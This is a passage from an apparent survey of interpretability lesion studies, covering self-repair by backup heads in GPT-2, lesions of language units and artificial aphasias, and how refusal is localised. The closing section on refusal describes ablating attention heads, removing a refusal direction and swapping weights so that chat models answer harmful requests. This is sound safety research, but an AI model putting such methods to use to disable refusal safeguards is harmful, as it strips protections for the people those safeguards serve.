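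Some of this repair comes from rescaling and involves no backup. Before computing the final scores, the model divides the residual stream by its overall size. Removing a head usually shrinks the stream, so the division enlarges whatever remains, including other components' support for the correct token. Rushing and Nanda estimate that, on the tokens where a head mattered most, this rescaling offset around 30% of the head's direct effect. They treat the figure as rough because the measurements were so noisy.

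They also traced repair to a small number of neurons that normally erase part of a head's output. If a head adds 1.0 to a score and a later neuron subtracts 0.7 in response, the net contribution is 0.3. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by 0.3 instead of 1.0. This counts as 0.7 of self-repair, although no other component has taken over the head's job.

### Whether backups switch on

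Later work suggests that this kind of opposition is routine. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, studied undamaged models on ordinary text and found that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer has just written. Doubling the earlier layer's output strengthened the reversal, and removing that output could turn the reversal into a boost. GPT-2 does not show this pattern, so the pattern can't explain the backup name movers.

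Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair in general is the release of opposition that was there all along. They asked four chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the effect on the verdict. Instead of deleting these neurons, they adjusted the signal in steps, from its normal strength (λ = 1) through no distinction between true and false (λ = 0) to the signal for the opposite verdict (λ = −1). The contribution of a later unit roughly followed a straight line:

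contribution = b + γλ

Suppose a unit contributes b = 1.0 without the signal and has a slope γ of −0.4, so that it contributes 0.6 in the intact model. Its contribution rises steadily as the signal weakens, though a researcher who compared only the two end states would see a backup switching on. In the study of chat models, 68 of 81 later units had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. In GPT-2 small's name circuit, seven of the ten heads that Ahmad and colleagues could test followed such a line, all with negative slopes. These results are good evidence for a gradual response in these two tasks, but they leave three of the ten heads unexplained, and the study of chat models covered only one token of one task.

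*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) separates the release of suppression from other responses. With ten retrieval heads removed from GPT-2 XL, total repair was 0.97, of which 0.51 came from components outside the known suppressing heads. That 0.51 may reflect help from genuine backups, but it is a net figure for all remaining heads and feed-forward layers, so it could include units of the kind that Ahmad and colleagues describe. Repair also appeared in Pythia-410M when the retrieval heads stayed active and only their weights were stored less precisely, so damage other than deletion can trigger it.

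Under either explanation, a test of necessity has the same problem, because the damage from removing a head is smaller than the head's contribution.

### Two routes to one answer

The name movers and their backups resemble Heimersheim and Nanda's circuit in which either of two components is enough, so that neither is necessary alone but the pair is. A joint ablation, which removes two routes, A and B, at once, distinguishes this arrangement from others. Here 1 stands for complete loss of the behaviour:

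| Arrangement | Damage without A | Damage without B | Damage without both | Both, minus the sum of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either route is enough | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| Both are required | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Each supplies half | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

A positive number in the last column means that the routes can substitute for each other. Gong, Lu and colleagues applied this test to the name circuit in *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026). On their prompts, removing the three name movers lowered GPT-2 small's margin from 2.57 to 2.29. Removing the name movers and the eight backups together did 1.9 times the total damage of removing each group separately.

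A researcher who checks a circuit by how much performance it recovers can easily miss backup heads. Wang and colleagues found that their full circuit, run without the rest of the model, came within 0.46 of the intact model's margin, while a smaller circuit without the backups and negative name movers came within 0.1. By that measure, the less complete circuit was better. They proposed a completeness test that removes the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model and checks that performance falls equally in both. The smaller circuit failed when they removed whole groups of heads. The full circuit passed that version, but a search for combinations that would make it fail found removals that left the two margins as much as 3.09 apart, so even the 26-head circuit is incomplete.

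It is hard to know which heads to ablate together, because GPT-2 small's 144 heads make 10,296 pairs and 487,344 sets of three. Measurements on the intact model don't always narrow the search. Gong and colleagues prove that a completely dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant component on every individual measure. Their method starts from a set of heads already known to matter. It ablates every remaining head twice, once with that set present and once with it removed, and ranks the heads by how much their effect grows when the set is removed. A documented backup ranked above a non-backup head about 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best ranking based on the intact model.

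Joint ablations need matched controls too. From 5,000 random sets of three heads, Gong and colleagues chose the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth and in the damage caused by removing them. When they removed these sets instead of the name movers, their method ranked the true backups slightly worse than chance. The backups evidently respond to the loss of the name movers rather than to damage in general.

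### Freezing the response

Researchers can also measure repair by preventing it. They remove a component while holding selected later components at the outputs they had in the intact model. Holding all later components fixed leaves only the removal's direct effect, while holding one group fixed shows how much of the repair depends on it.

When Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and left the backups free to adjust, the backups' combined direct contribution to the margin rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When they also froze the backups, the margin fell by a further 0.57, so the backups had compensated for part of the removal. This drop was smaller than the rise of 1.11 that freezing prevented, probably because other components could still adjust. The starting value of 0.57 also shows that some of the backups already contributed to the margin in the intact model, which fits a gradual response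 better than an on-off switch.

Freezing also puts the model in a state that may never occur in normal use, because the frozen components keep sending the signals they would send if the removed heads still worked.

### Ablation on altered inputs

A second route can substitute for the first on some prompts but not others, so a researcher can choose an input on which one route fails and ablate the other. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) uses this design to test whether recovery from corrupted text depends on particular heads. It replaces the attention patterns of four, six or all eight heads, one layer at a time, with equal attention to the current and all earlier tokens, on inputs corrupted at rates of 10, 30 and 50%.

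A 2026 experiment on Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat, a small chat model, shows how much the choice of input can matter. The prompt names four fruits (peach, orange, grape and mango), then lists them again, leaving the last for the model to fill in. The clean prompt repeats peach, orange and grape, so the answer is mango. The altered prompt repeats peach, mango and grape, so the answer is orange. The score for mango minus the score for orange was +9.35 on the clean prompt and −10.72 on the altered one, so the model answered both correctly.

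Zeroing all 16 attention heads in layer 12 left 92.6% of the margin on the clean prompt. On the altered prompt, the same ablation moved the difference to +0.08, leaving almost no preference between the two fruits. The model therefore needed the layer on the altered prompt but hardly used it on the clean one. A patching experiment had not revealed this dependence on the prompt. Copying the layer's attention output from the clean run into the altered run closed 79.9% of the gap between them, which made the layer look decisive.

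The wording of the prompts suggests that layer 12 may be needed only when copying gives the wrong answer. On the clean prompt, the count repeats the fruits in their original order, so the model can continue copying the list and arrive at mango. On the altered prompt, copying also leads to mango, which is now wrong, so the model has to work out which fruit is missing, which is harder. The experiment did not test this explanation, and it used a single pair of prompts and zero ablation, which can exaggerate damage. Still, a researcher who tried only the clean prompt would have concluded that the layer was unnecessary.

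### The same task in other models

Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, tested whether other models rely on the same groups of heads, using 12 combinations of task and model. The four tasks were the name task, completing a span of years with a later year, continuing a sequence such as the days of the week, and recalling which city a person lives in. The three models were Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B, which activates about a billion of its seven billion parameters at a time. Xu selected heads by what they attend to, replaced their outputs with averages, and checked the main results against ten random sets of heads from the same layers.

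On the name task, removing each group changed accuracy by the following number of percentage points:

| Heads removed | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| S-inhibition | −33 | −32 | +1 |
| Name-mover | +7 | −17 | −18 |

All three models ranked the right name above the wrong one on more than 99% of prompts, but each depended most on a different group of heads. Accuracy alone can understate a group's effect. Removing the S-inhibition heads from OLMoE barely changed its accuracy but cut the right name's margin over the wrong one from 3.95 to 0.95.

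Xu reports that no two of the 12 combinations had both the same strongest group and a comparable effect. This is partly because effect sizes vary so much. Previous-token heads were the strongest group in five of the 12, including three of the four tasks in OLMoE. The name task offers the clearest evidence that models can solve one problem in different ways. But Xu tested only one trained copy of each model, so even there, some of the differences could come from the random start of training.

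GPT-2 small is missing from the comparison because it put the right name ahead on only 57% of Xu's prompts. Wang and colleagues measured 99.3% for the same model, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7% accuracy, so the prompts or the scoring probably differed.

In Pythia, removing the name-mover heads alone slightly improved accuracy, while removing the S-inhibition heads alone lowered it by 33 points. Removing both groups lowered it by 53 points and moved the margin from +4.00 to −0.47, in favour of the wrong name. Xu interprets these late heads as a redundant pathway alongside the early previous-token heads. But removing the early heads alone lowered accuracy by 82 points, which could not happen if the late heads could replace them. The results fit better with two stages of one process, with some redundancy inside the later stage.

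### Does redundancy refute specialisation?

GPT-2 small does not need its three name movers to complete these sentences, because backup heads can replace them. The name movers may still be specialised, since a specialised head can have a substitute. Ablating such a head alone does not reveal its specialisation, because the measured damage is small on every task.

To test whether a head and its substitutes are specialised, researchers can remove them together and then measure the effect on other tasks. Gong and colleagues ran a test close to this. Removing the three name movers and eight backups greatly impaired the model on the name task, but shifted its predictions on unrelated text by only 0.09, measured by KL divergence, a standard measure of difference. Removing the name movers with eight random heads shifted them by 0.24. The 11 heads therefore look like a specialised group with spare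 capacity, although a fuller test would include other tasks that involve copying.

Redundancy would count against specialisation if general-purpose machinery did the repair. Some of the repair is general-purpose, since removing almost any head rescales the residual stream. But Rushing and Nanda saw the backup name movers copying names in ordinary text with nothing removed, so they are probably additional name movers rather than heads that act only when others are removed. On this view, the residual stream still carries a signal that a name is needed after the earlier heads are removed, and later heads that can also copy names respond to it.

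The amount of redundancy may also depend on the function. Rushing and Nanda had the impression that previous-token and induction heads, which many tasks rely on, do not undergo self-repair. Pythia's performance collapsed without its previous-token heads, which fits that impression, but OLMo did the name task slightly better without its own.

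## Lesion studies of language abilities

GPT-2 small's name movers serve one narrow task. Some researchers look instead for parts of a model that serve a whole domain, such as language, and borrow their methods from neurology. Damage to the brain's language areas causes aphasia, a loss of language that can leave other abilities largely intact, such as doing arithmetic or working out what another person believes. Neurologists have long used such cases to infer what different parts of the brain do. Researchers can damage a language model deliberately, and they often call this damage a lesion.

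### A brain-scan test for language units

Neuroscientists find a person's language areas with a localiser, a short experiment that compares brain activity while the person reads sentences with activity while they read strings of made-up words. The areas that respond more to sentences count as the language network. This comparison excludes basic visual areas, which respond about equally to both.

AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2024), in *The LLM Language Network*, ran this test on 18 language models, using 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 strings of 12 non-words. Each unit was a single dimension of the residual stream after one layer, so a model with 32 layers and 4,096 dimensions has 131,072 units. For each unit they calculated a t-value, the difference between its average activity in the two conditions divided by the uncertainty in that difference. They defined the model's language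 network as the units with the highest t-values. These units also responded more strongly to ordinary sentences than to arithmetic or computer code.

To test whether models need these units, AlKhamissi and colleagues ablated them in ten models. They scored the models on two tests of grammar, SyntaxGym and BLiMP, and on GLUE, a broader test of language understanding. As a control, they ablated an equal number of randomly chosen units, three times per model. Averaging their results over the ten models and three tests gives these scores, out of 100:

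| Units ablated | Language units | Random units |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.3 | 73.3 |
| 0.125% | 61.0 | 73.1 |
| 1% | 44.8 | 70.9 |

For the smaller lesion, AlKhamissi and colleagues report an effect size (Cohen's d, the difference in averages divided by the spread of scores) of 0.8 for language units, which is conventionally considered large, and 0.1 for random ones. The larger lesion lowered some models' scores almost to chance. On BLiMP, which asks a model to choose the grammatical sentence from a pair, LLaMA-2-13B fell from 84.8 to 51.4, where guessing would score 50. The effect varied between models, and the smaller lesion lowered Gemma-2B's score by 24 points but LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct's by less than 2.

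The same approach gave mixed results for other abilities. To find reasoning units, AlKhamissi and colleagues compared activity on hard and easy sums. To find social units, they compared stories about a person's false belief with stories about an outdated photograph. They then ablated the top 1% of units in ten instruction-following models. Only three models showed signs of a reasoning network, and four showed signs of a social one.

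The evidence for the reasoning networks is weak even in those three models. A network for demanding thought should matter most on hard problems, but ablating it in Phi-3.5-Mini lowered the score by 14.0 points on the easiest maths questions and 4.6 on the hardest. Some of the other models could hardly have shown a loss. Falcon-7B-Instruct scored 24.8% before any ablation, about the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Not finding a reasoning network in such a model is weak evidence about how more capable models are organised.

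### Three objections

In *Are Formal and Functional Linguistic Mechanisms Dissociated in Language Models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2026) dispute that these units form a language network. They first object that zero ablation can do damage unrelated to any information the units carry.

They also suspect that the localiser picks out outliers, units whose values can be 20 times as large as those of other units in the same layer. Just storing such values less precisely can ruin a model. The random control doesn't exclude this explanation, because a random 1% of units will usually miss any particular outlier. Gemma-2B may be an exception. Ablating a random 1% of its units lowered its score by 9.5 points, compared with at most 2.9 in the other nine models, so some of the random sets may have included essential units.

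The t-value gives some protection against outliers because it divides by variability. A unit whose values are 20 times as large and vary 20 times as much gets the same score as an ordinary unit. But if a unit's value is large and nearly constant, a slight shift between sentences and non-words is enough to give it a high score. The massive activations in LLaMA2-7B are of this kind, and they occur in the residual stream, where AlKhamissi and colleagues made their lesions. Setting these activations to zero wrecks the model's performance, but replacing them with their mean does not. Mean ablation of the language units would therefore show how much of the lesion damage comes from losing large constants.

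The last objection is that the lesions may not affect language selectively. Hanna and colleagues criticise an earlier study of a "core linguistic region" for not checking whether its lesions harmed language more than other abilities. The same objection applies here, because all three tests of the language lesions were tests of language. AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that selectivity is hard to test in a text-only model. A person with aphasia can work on a problem that does not involve words, but a text-only model that no longer understands sentences will fail at anything posed in sentences. Their experiments therefore show that these units matter far more than random ones, but not that they serve language in particular.

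### Comparing circuits for form and function

Hanna and colleagues instead looked for separation by comparing circuits. Five tasks tested the form of language, such as making a verb agree with its subject or forming the plural of a made-up word. Five functional tasks tested what a speaker does with language. These included recalling a capital city, keeping track of objects in boxes, completing a span of years with a later year, and the name task from the previous section. In five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, they searched for each task's circuit, the smallest set of connections that preserved at least 85% of the model's performance. To test a set, they replaced the signals on all other connections with signals from an altered prompt. Average circuit size ranged from 0.4% to 4.8% of a model's connections, depending on the task.

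They compared circuits by two measures. Overlap is the number of connections that two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in either. Cross-task faithfulness is how much of one task a model can do with only the other task's circuit intact:

faithfulness = (score with the circuit − score on the altered prompt) ÷ (score of the intact model − score on the altered prompt)

Suppose the intact model scores 4 and the altered prompt, which calls for a different answer, gives −2. A borrowed circuit that scores −1.34 has recovered 0.66 of the 6 points, a faithfulness of 0.11. The medians were as follows:

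| Tasks compared | Overlap | Cross-task faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Two form tasks | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Two functional tasks | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| One of each | 0.11 | 0.01 or 0.05, depending on direction |

Circuits for form tasks overlapped with each other only slightly more than they did with circuits for function tasks. If one network handled the form of language, form circuits should overlap heavily with each other and hardly at all with the rest. Even very similar tasks score well below 1 on this measure. For example, the overlap between naming a country's capital and naming a capital's country was 0.43.

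Cross-task faithfulness, which measures how well one task's circuit performs another task, gives more support for a division. When Hanna and colleagues grouped tasks by this measure, all five form tasks fell into one group, whether they built the circuits from connections, whole components or single dimensions of a component's output. But one form task's circuit typically recovered only about a tenth of the model's performance on another form task, so most of what each task needs lies outside what the circuits share.

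Every circuit included every feed-forward layer, and 69% of the connections common to all circuits ran from one feed-forward layer to another, throughout the depth of the model. Excluding the common connections cut the circuits to half their size or less but lowered the median overlap only from 0.11 to 0.10. Sharing layers is compatible with the separate groups of neurons that Han and colleagues found, because the main analysis treats a whole feed-forward layer as one component, and two tasks can use different neurons within the same layer.

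Hanna and colleagues tested whether functional tasks overlap with form tasks only because their prompts are in English. They rewrote the functional tasks without sentences, so that the task about years became "1842 < 18", and found similar overlaps in Llama-3 8B. In a 2025 preprint of the study, they had tried plain arithmetic and the repetition of random tokens, whose circuits overlapped with those of the form tasks by 0.09 on average. So the shared connections do not just process English sentences.

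### Artificial aphasias

Studies of aphasia distinguish between different kinds of language failure. People with Broca's aphasia speak in short, effortful phrases and drop small grammatical words, but understand others fairly well. People with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but convey little content, and they understand poorly. If a model had separate parts for grammar and meaning, damaging the grammar part should produce Broca-like text, and damaging the meaning part should produce Wernicke-like text.

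Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, damaged selected parts of language models and recorded the resulting symptoms. They used five models with about a billion parameters each. Every lesion zeroed 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the weights in one matrix in one layer. Four of the seven kinds of matrix belong to attention and three to the feed-forward layer. The 2,528 lesioned models produced 112,426 responses to tasks such as describing something or repeating a sentence. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, checked each response for 21 symptoms, such as unclear meaning or missing function words.

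Feed-forward and attention lesions did about equal damage overall, with at least one symptom appearing in 59.4% and 56.8% of responses respectively. The mixture of symptoms differed, with feed-forward lesions shifting responses towards vague content, stock phrases and drifting off topic, while attention lesions did more harm to fluency and word forms. This difference was statistically reliable and appeared in all three model families, but it was small. The distance between the two average profiles, which combines the differences across all symptoms, was 3.7 percentage points. It rose to about 8 points when the lesion zeroed an entire matrix. Roll and colleagues obtained similar results when they replaced weights with their averages instead of zeros, so zeroing alone does not explain the pattern.

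Symptoms also depended on the depth of the lesion. Several grammatical symptoms, including missing function words, were most common after lesions in the very first layers, while false starts and halting speech peaked about 60% of the way through. Lesions beyond about 70% of the depth had almost no effect. In a model with 7 billion parameters, damage to a single layer produced no detectable symptoms, but damage to several layers at once did. Larger models may have more redundancy, which would make single-layer lesions less informative.

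Roll and colleagues scored 6,000 samples of human speech in the same way, five-sixths of them from people with aphasia. Word-finding trouble appeared in 22.2% of the human samples and 0.3% of the model responses, while repetition loops appeared in 10.9% and 43.4%. In a smaller set that speech therapists had annotated, 50 of 306 human texts and none of the 255 model texts fitted a classical syndrome. The lesions reveal differences between a model's parts, but those parts don't correspond to the ones that a stroke damages.

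*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) works in the opposite direction, from a chosen symptom to the lesion that produces it. The researchers trained a classifier on transcripts of people with and without aphasia, adding a separate class for machine gibberish so that broken output would not pass as aphasia. They asked 11 models for the story of Cinderella or instructions for making a sandwich, and searched for attention heads whose removal made the answer look aphasic. They ranked the heads by the effect of zeroing each one alone, then zeroed them cumulatively in that order until the classifier gave the target class a probability above 0.5. Finally, they restored any heads that did not need to be removed to get that result.

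The search succeeded in 54 of 66 combinations of model, task and target. With 101 heads removed, Llama-2-13B-chat reduced the story of Cinderella to "to tell a tale of Ct.. to tell me", although it still generated a statement that it knew the story. On their own, these successes suggest that a model has one set of heads for grammar and another for meaning.

The overlap between lesions contradicts this. If two lesions were random draws from a model's N heads, the expected number of shared heads would be

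expected overlap = (heads in lesion 1 × heads in lesion 2) ÷ N

Over the 13 pairs in which both searches succeeded, the Broca-like and Wernicke-like lesions shared 517 heads, compared with 165 expected by chance. In Llama-2-7B-chat, for example, the Broca-like lesion for the Cinderella task has 42 of the model's 1,024 heads and the Wernicke-like lesion has 276, so they would share about 11 by chance. When removing a single head made an answer more Broca-like, it usually made the answer more Wernicke-like too.

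On other prompts, the Broca-like and Wernicke-like lesions produced the intended type of aphasia in only 1 of 184 scored answers. Instead, they impaired the models generally. Across all 54 lesions, the median lesioned model answered 4 of 15 short questions correctly, compared with 8.5 for the intact models. A search that tries many combinations of heads against one answer can find a combination that gives that answer the desired form by chance. The results were also fragile, since restoring one head's normal activity while the model read the prompt usually removed the aphasic character of the answer. However, 80% of the resulting answers were gibberish and only 13% resembled healthy speech.

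A second experiment in *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* suggests that models represent the difference between Broca's and Wernicke's aphasia in the residual stream, even without a separate set of heads for each. For each type, the researchers subtracted the average residual-stream activity on healthy transcripts from the average on aphasic ones, then added the resulting direction to intact models. On new prompts, at least one of two human experts recognised the intended type in 44 of 76 Broca answers and 44 of 77 Wernicke answers. The two directions were nearly parallel, but the small difference between them helped determine which type the model produced.

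### Lesions in expert-based and dense models

All 11 of those models are dense, so every token passes through the same feed-forward weights. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token to only a few of its many sub-networks, called experts, and this might encourage the experts to specialise. *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compares OLMo, a dense model, with OLMoE, a related model that has 64 experts in each of its 16 layers and uses eight per token.

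Researchers trained copies of each model on transcripts of Broca's or Wernicke's aphasia and ranked the model's parts by how strongly this training affected them. They used the ranking to select up to 2% of the parts and overwrote their weights with random values. They measured the damage with a text version of a clinical test scored from 0 to 100, on which the intact models scored about 94. Lesions to the selected parts lowered the score more than random lesions of the same size did.

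In the dense model, the Broca and Wernicke lesions ended up doing similar damage. In the expert-based model, the Wernicke lesion lowered the score faster, with the widest gap at 2%. Wang, Zheng and colleagues take this as a sign that experts separate language functions more clearly. They also found that the experts linked to each type mattered for particular grammatical phenomena, while the corresponding parts of the dense model mattered slightly for many of them.

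The gap in scores is weak evidence for separate functions. A single overall score can show that one lesion is worse than another, but showing separate functions requires each lesion to impair something the other spares. The curves would separate in the same way if the Wernicke lesion hit more important experts. The lesions also differ between models, since a 2% lesion covers about 20 whole experts in OLMoE but scattered single feed-forward dimensions in OLMo. A fairer comparison would match the two models on the number of weights destroyed, or on total damage, and report the parts of the clinical test separately.

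### From double dissociation to modules

Even a clean double dissociation, in which each of two lesions impairs a different task and spares the other, may not reveal two modules. A module in the strong sense is a part that serves only one function and that other functions don't need. As Roll and colleagues recount, Plaut and Shallice showed in 1993 that graded damage to a small neural network can produce crossed deficits without separate modules. Plaut developed the objection in a 1995 paper, *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*.

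One neural network read words aloud by way of their meanings. Damage to the connections leading from spelling to meaning impaired its reading of abstract words more than concrete ones. Severe damage to a second set of connections, which cleaned up a rough first version of the meaning, impaired concrete words more. Both kinds of word used both sets of connections, but concrete words had more features of meaning, so they relied more on the clean-up. A neurologist who saw two patients with these symptoms might wrongly infer that each kind of word had a separate module.

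In a simple example, a model has two parts, A and B, with 100 neurons each. It can do task 1 if at least 60 neurons remain in A and 20 in B, and task 2 if at least 20 remain in A and 60 in B.

| Damage | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Half of A | fails | works |
| Half of B | works | fails |
| All of A | fails | fails |
| All of B | fails | fails |

The first two rows form a perfect double dissociation, yet both tasks need both parts. Only complete removal reveals this.

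A double dissociation can still support the claim that a pathway is functionally specialised for one task, but it does not show that the other task can do without that pathway. If the two tasks depended equally on the same parts, a lesion could impair one and spare the other only by chance. Part A does matter more to task 1, and Plaut's two sets of connections did have different functions.

Plaut found that lesions of the same size in the same place could have quite different effects, depending on which connections they happened to destroy, so a striking single case may be unrepresentative. Neurologists have to work with the injuries their patients have, but researchers studying a language model can repeat a lesion with many random draws, increase it until the whole part is gone, and test the result on new prompts. Testing on new prompts matters because some aphasia-like lesions no longer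 matched the same type of aphasia when the prompts changed.

Hanna and colleagues also argue against modules, on the grounds that if a module must be both necessary and sufficient for its task, a task that several different circuits can perform has no single module. They suggest that cross-task faithfulness, the degree to which one task's circuit can perform another task, is a sign of this redundancy. But the median is only 0.11, which is weak evidence, since a circuit that recovers about a ninth of the performance on a task can hardly replace that task's own circuit. Redundancy is also compatible with specialisation, because it can exist within a specialised group, as it does among the name movers and their backups.

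None of the lesion experiments in this section tests lesions from two domains on both domains' tasks. AlKhamissi and colleagues tested language lesions on language and reasoning lesions on maths, but neither on the other's task. Han and colleagues did make this comparison, and their result supports specialisation. But they disrupted only 0.1% of a model's neurons at a time, which corresponds to the partial damage in the first two rows of the example, so a larger lesion might still have impaired every domain.

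## Refusing harmful requests

Lesion experiments work better for refusal than for language, because a model that stops refusing can still read and answer requests, which lets researchers check whether the lesion spared its other abilities. The results conflict on whether refusal has its own pathway. Altering one attention head made one model answer most harmful requests, but removing groups of heads from other models sometimes changed almost nothing.

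### One attention head in Llama-2

The best-known evidence that refusal is concentrated in particular attention heads comes from *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2024). The researchers studied Llama-2-7b-chat, which has 1,024 heads. For each harmful request, they found the head whose alteration most changed the model's predictions, then had the model answer with that head altered. Averaged over three sets of requests, the rate of harmful answers rose from 4% to 64%. In Vicuna-7b, which comes from the same base model, it rose from 27% to 55%.

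The head that mattered most could differ between requests, but the effect was still large when Zhou and colleagues chose one head for a whole set of requests. Altering the chosen head raised the rate by 0.58 on one set and 0.63 on another, while altering most of the other heads one at a time had a negligible effect. Altering the chosen head only slightly lowered scores on five general tests, including reading comprehension and common-sense questions, which suggests that it is specialised.

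It is less clear that refusal needs the head. The alteration that Zhou and colleagues call an ablation made the head attend equally to the current token and every earlier one, so the head still added a signal to the residual stream, now a blend of the whole prompt. They also shrank heads' outputs almost to nothing, which is close to zero ablation. When they chose heads using a whole set of requests, shrinking between one and five of them changed the rate of harmful answers by no more than 0.03. When they chose heads separately for each request, shrinking one head raised the rate by at most 0.07, and shrinking five raised it by 0.28 on one set of requests and 0.44 on the other.

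Zhou and colleagues conclude that these heads matter because they extract information about harm, and that redundancy can hide their importance when their output disappears. The blended signal may also disrupt later components by supplying the input they would get from a prompt in which nothing stands out, rather than just removing information. The two methods' top ten heads overlapped little, so the comparison may not involve the same heads. The rise from 0.04 to 0.64 shows that one head can have a large influence on refusal, but not that refusal fails without it.

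### One direction in the residual stream

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi and colleagues, 2024) also claims that a behaviour is concentrated, in this case refusal in a single direction. According to *Localizing Safety Alignment* (Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari, 2026), Arditi and colleagues found such a direction in every model they studied. Removing it suppressed refusals, which is evidence of necessity, and adding it made the models refuse harmless requests, which is evidence of sufficiency.

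Many attention heads and feed-forward layers can add to the residual stream along the same direction, and removing that direction cancels all of their contributions at once. Refusal could therefore depend on a single direction even if half the model's components contributed to it.

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025), as Zong and colleagues describe it, Wollschläger and colleagues argue that refusal occupies cones with several dimensions, each containing many directions that can mediate it, rather than a single direction. A cone consists of all the mixtures of a few basic directions in positive amounts, so if directions a and b both lie in the cone, 2a + b does too. This is compatible with the single-direction finding, because removing one direction from the stream also removes part of every other direction that is not perpendicular to it. A researcher who removes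 one direction and sees refusals disappear may therefore have weakened several.

Researchers can also rank attention heads by how much each one adds along the refusal direction. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) ranked heads this way in four chat models and disabled the top-ranked heads for each of 50 harmful prompts. Harmful answers became much more common after a moderate number of heads were disabled. In the paper's Llama-3 example, the model complied after 50 of its 1,024 heads were disabled. In Llama-2, some heads ranked near the top for every prompt. This is evidence that refusal needs a group of heads making up perhaps a twentieth of the total, which is much less concentrated than dependence on one head.

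### Moving weights between models

Zong and colleagues changed models' weights instead of their activity. They took two aligned models, which developers had trained to refuse harmful requests, and paired each with an unaligned model of the same design. They then copied some of each aligned model's weights into its partner and counted how many requests the partner refused. This tests which weights are sufficient to produce refusals in a model that lacked them, but not whether the aligned model would stop refusing without those weights.

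The larger test used 100 harmful requests that the aligned model RealSafe-R1-7B refused and its partner model answered. Copying all the aligned model's feed-forward weights into the partner made it refuse 61 of the requests, while copying all the attention weights made it refuse 8. The other 39 refusals must require something besides the feed-forward weights.

To find the most important depth, Zong and colleagues divided the feed-forward layers into blocks of four and added the blocks one at a time, always choosing the one that brought the most refusals. They ran this search for both pairs of models on three sets of 30 requests, and in all six searches the first choice was layers 8 to 11. The margins were small, however. These are the refusals that each block produced alone:

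| Aligned model | Set of requests | Layers 8 to 11 | Best other block |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealSafe-R1-7B | TwinPrompt | 7 | 6 |
| RealSafe-R1-7B | SGXSTest | 3 | 3 |
| RealSafe-R1-7B | AdvBench | 10 | 9 |
| saferlhf_ultra_sft | TwinPrompt | 2 | 1 |
| saferlhf_ultra_sft | SGXSTest | 0 | 0 |
| saferlhf_ultra_sft | AdvBench | 1 | 0 |

In the comparisons used to choose a block of layers, layers 8 to 11 never led by more than one refusal. Zong and colleagues broke the two ties by choosing the block that produced more safe answers that weren't refusals. On the 100 requests, layers 8 to 11 produced 13 refusals and the next-best block produced 11. In the same test, copying both attention and feed-forward weights from the second half of the model, which excludes layers 8 to 11, produced 44 refusals, compared with 24 for the first half. The results are much better evidence of a special role for feed-forward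 weights than for those four layers.

Zhou and colleagues made the opposite kind of swap, putting the base model's attention weights into an aligned model and leaving its other weights unchanged. The model remained almost as safe as before. Safety training's changes to attention were therefore largely unnecessary for refusal in that model, even though altering one head's attention pattern disrupted it. The same swap still needs to be done with feed-forward weights. If refusals then fell sharply, the aligned feed-forward weights would be necessary as well as partly sufficient.

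### Recognising harm and producing a refusal

The contrast between attention and feed-forward weights makes sense if recognising harm and refusing are separate steps, and Zhao and colleagues found a separate direction for each. In *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, Weng, He and colleagues (2026) compared 18 chat models with the base models they were trained from to see which components contribute to each step.

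They used probes to measure how readable harmfulness was in each component's output. To measure refusal, they calculated how far each output moved the residual stream towards words typical of refusals and away from words typical of compliance, then compared harmful with harmless prompts. Harmfulness was more readable in attention outputs than in feed-forward outputs in all 36 models, and it was already readable before safety training. Training mainly changed the second step, refusal. The feed-forward layers' push towards refusal on harmful prompts grew in all 18 pairs, and the typical share of that push from the last quarter of the network rose from 23% to 64%.

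These measurements describe what components contribute, so Weng and colleagues also intervened. They ran a model on a harmless prompt but inserted attention outputs from a matched harmful prompt at selected layers. In another condition they did the same while holding selected later feed-forward layers at their normal outputs for the harmless prompt. The table gives the number of harmless requests, out of 100, that each model refused:

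| Model | Unaltered | Harmful attention outputs inserted | Inserted, with later feed-forward layers held at normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-12B | 14 | 58 | 16 |
| Qwen3-8B | 11 | 39 | 14 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11 | 24 | 14 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 29 | 29 | 31 |

In the first three models, the attention outputs were enough to cause extra refusals, but most of the effect depended on the later feed-forward layers responding. Holding feed-forward outputs at their normal values removed 27 to 83% of the shift towards refusal words, while doing the same to attention outputs at the same depths removed at most 19%, so the type of component matters. The exact layers may matter less. In Gemma4-12B, holding a random set of later feed-forward layers at normal removed 74% of the shift, compared with 82% for the selected set, though in Qwen3-8B the figures were 30% and 65%. The account fits Qwen3.5-9B much less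 well, because the transplant shifted the model towards refusal words without adding any refusals, and holding the selected feed-forward layers at normal removed less than a fifth of that shift.

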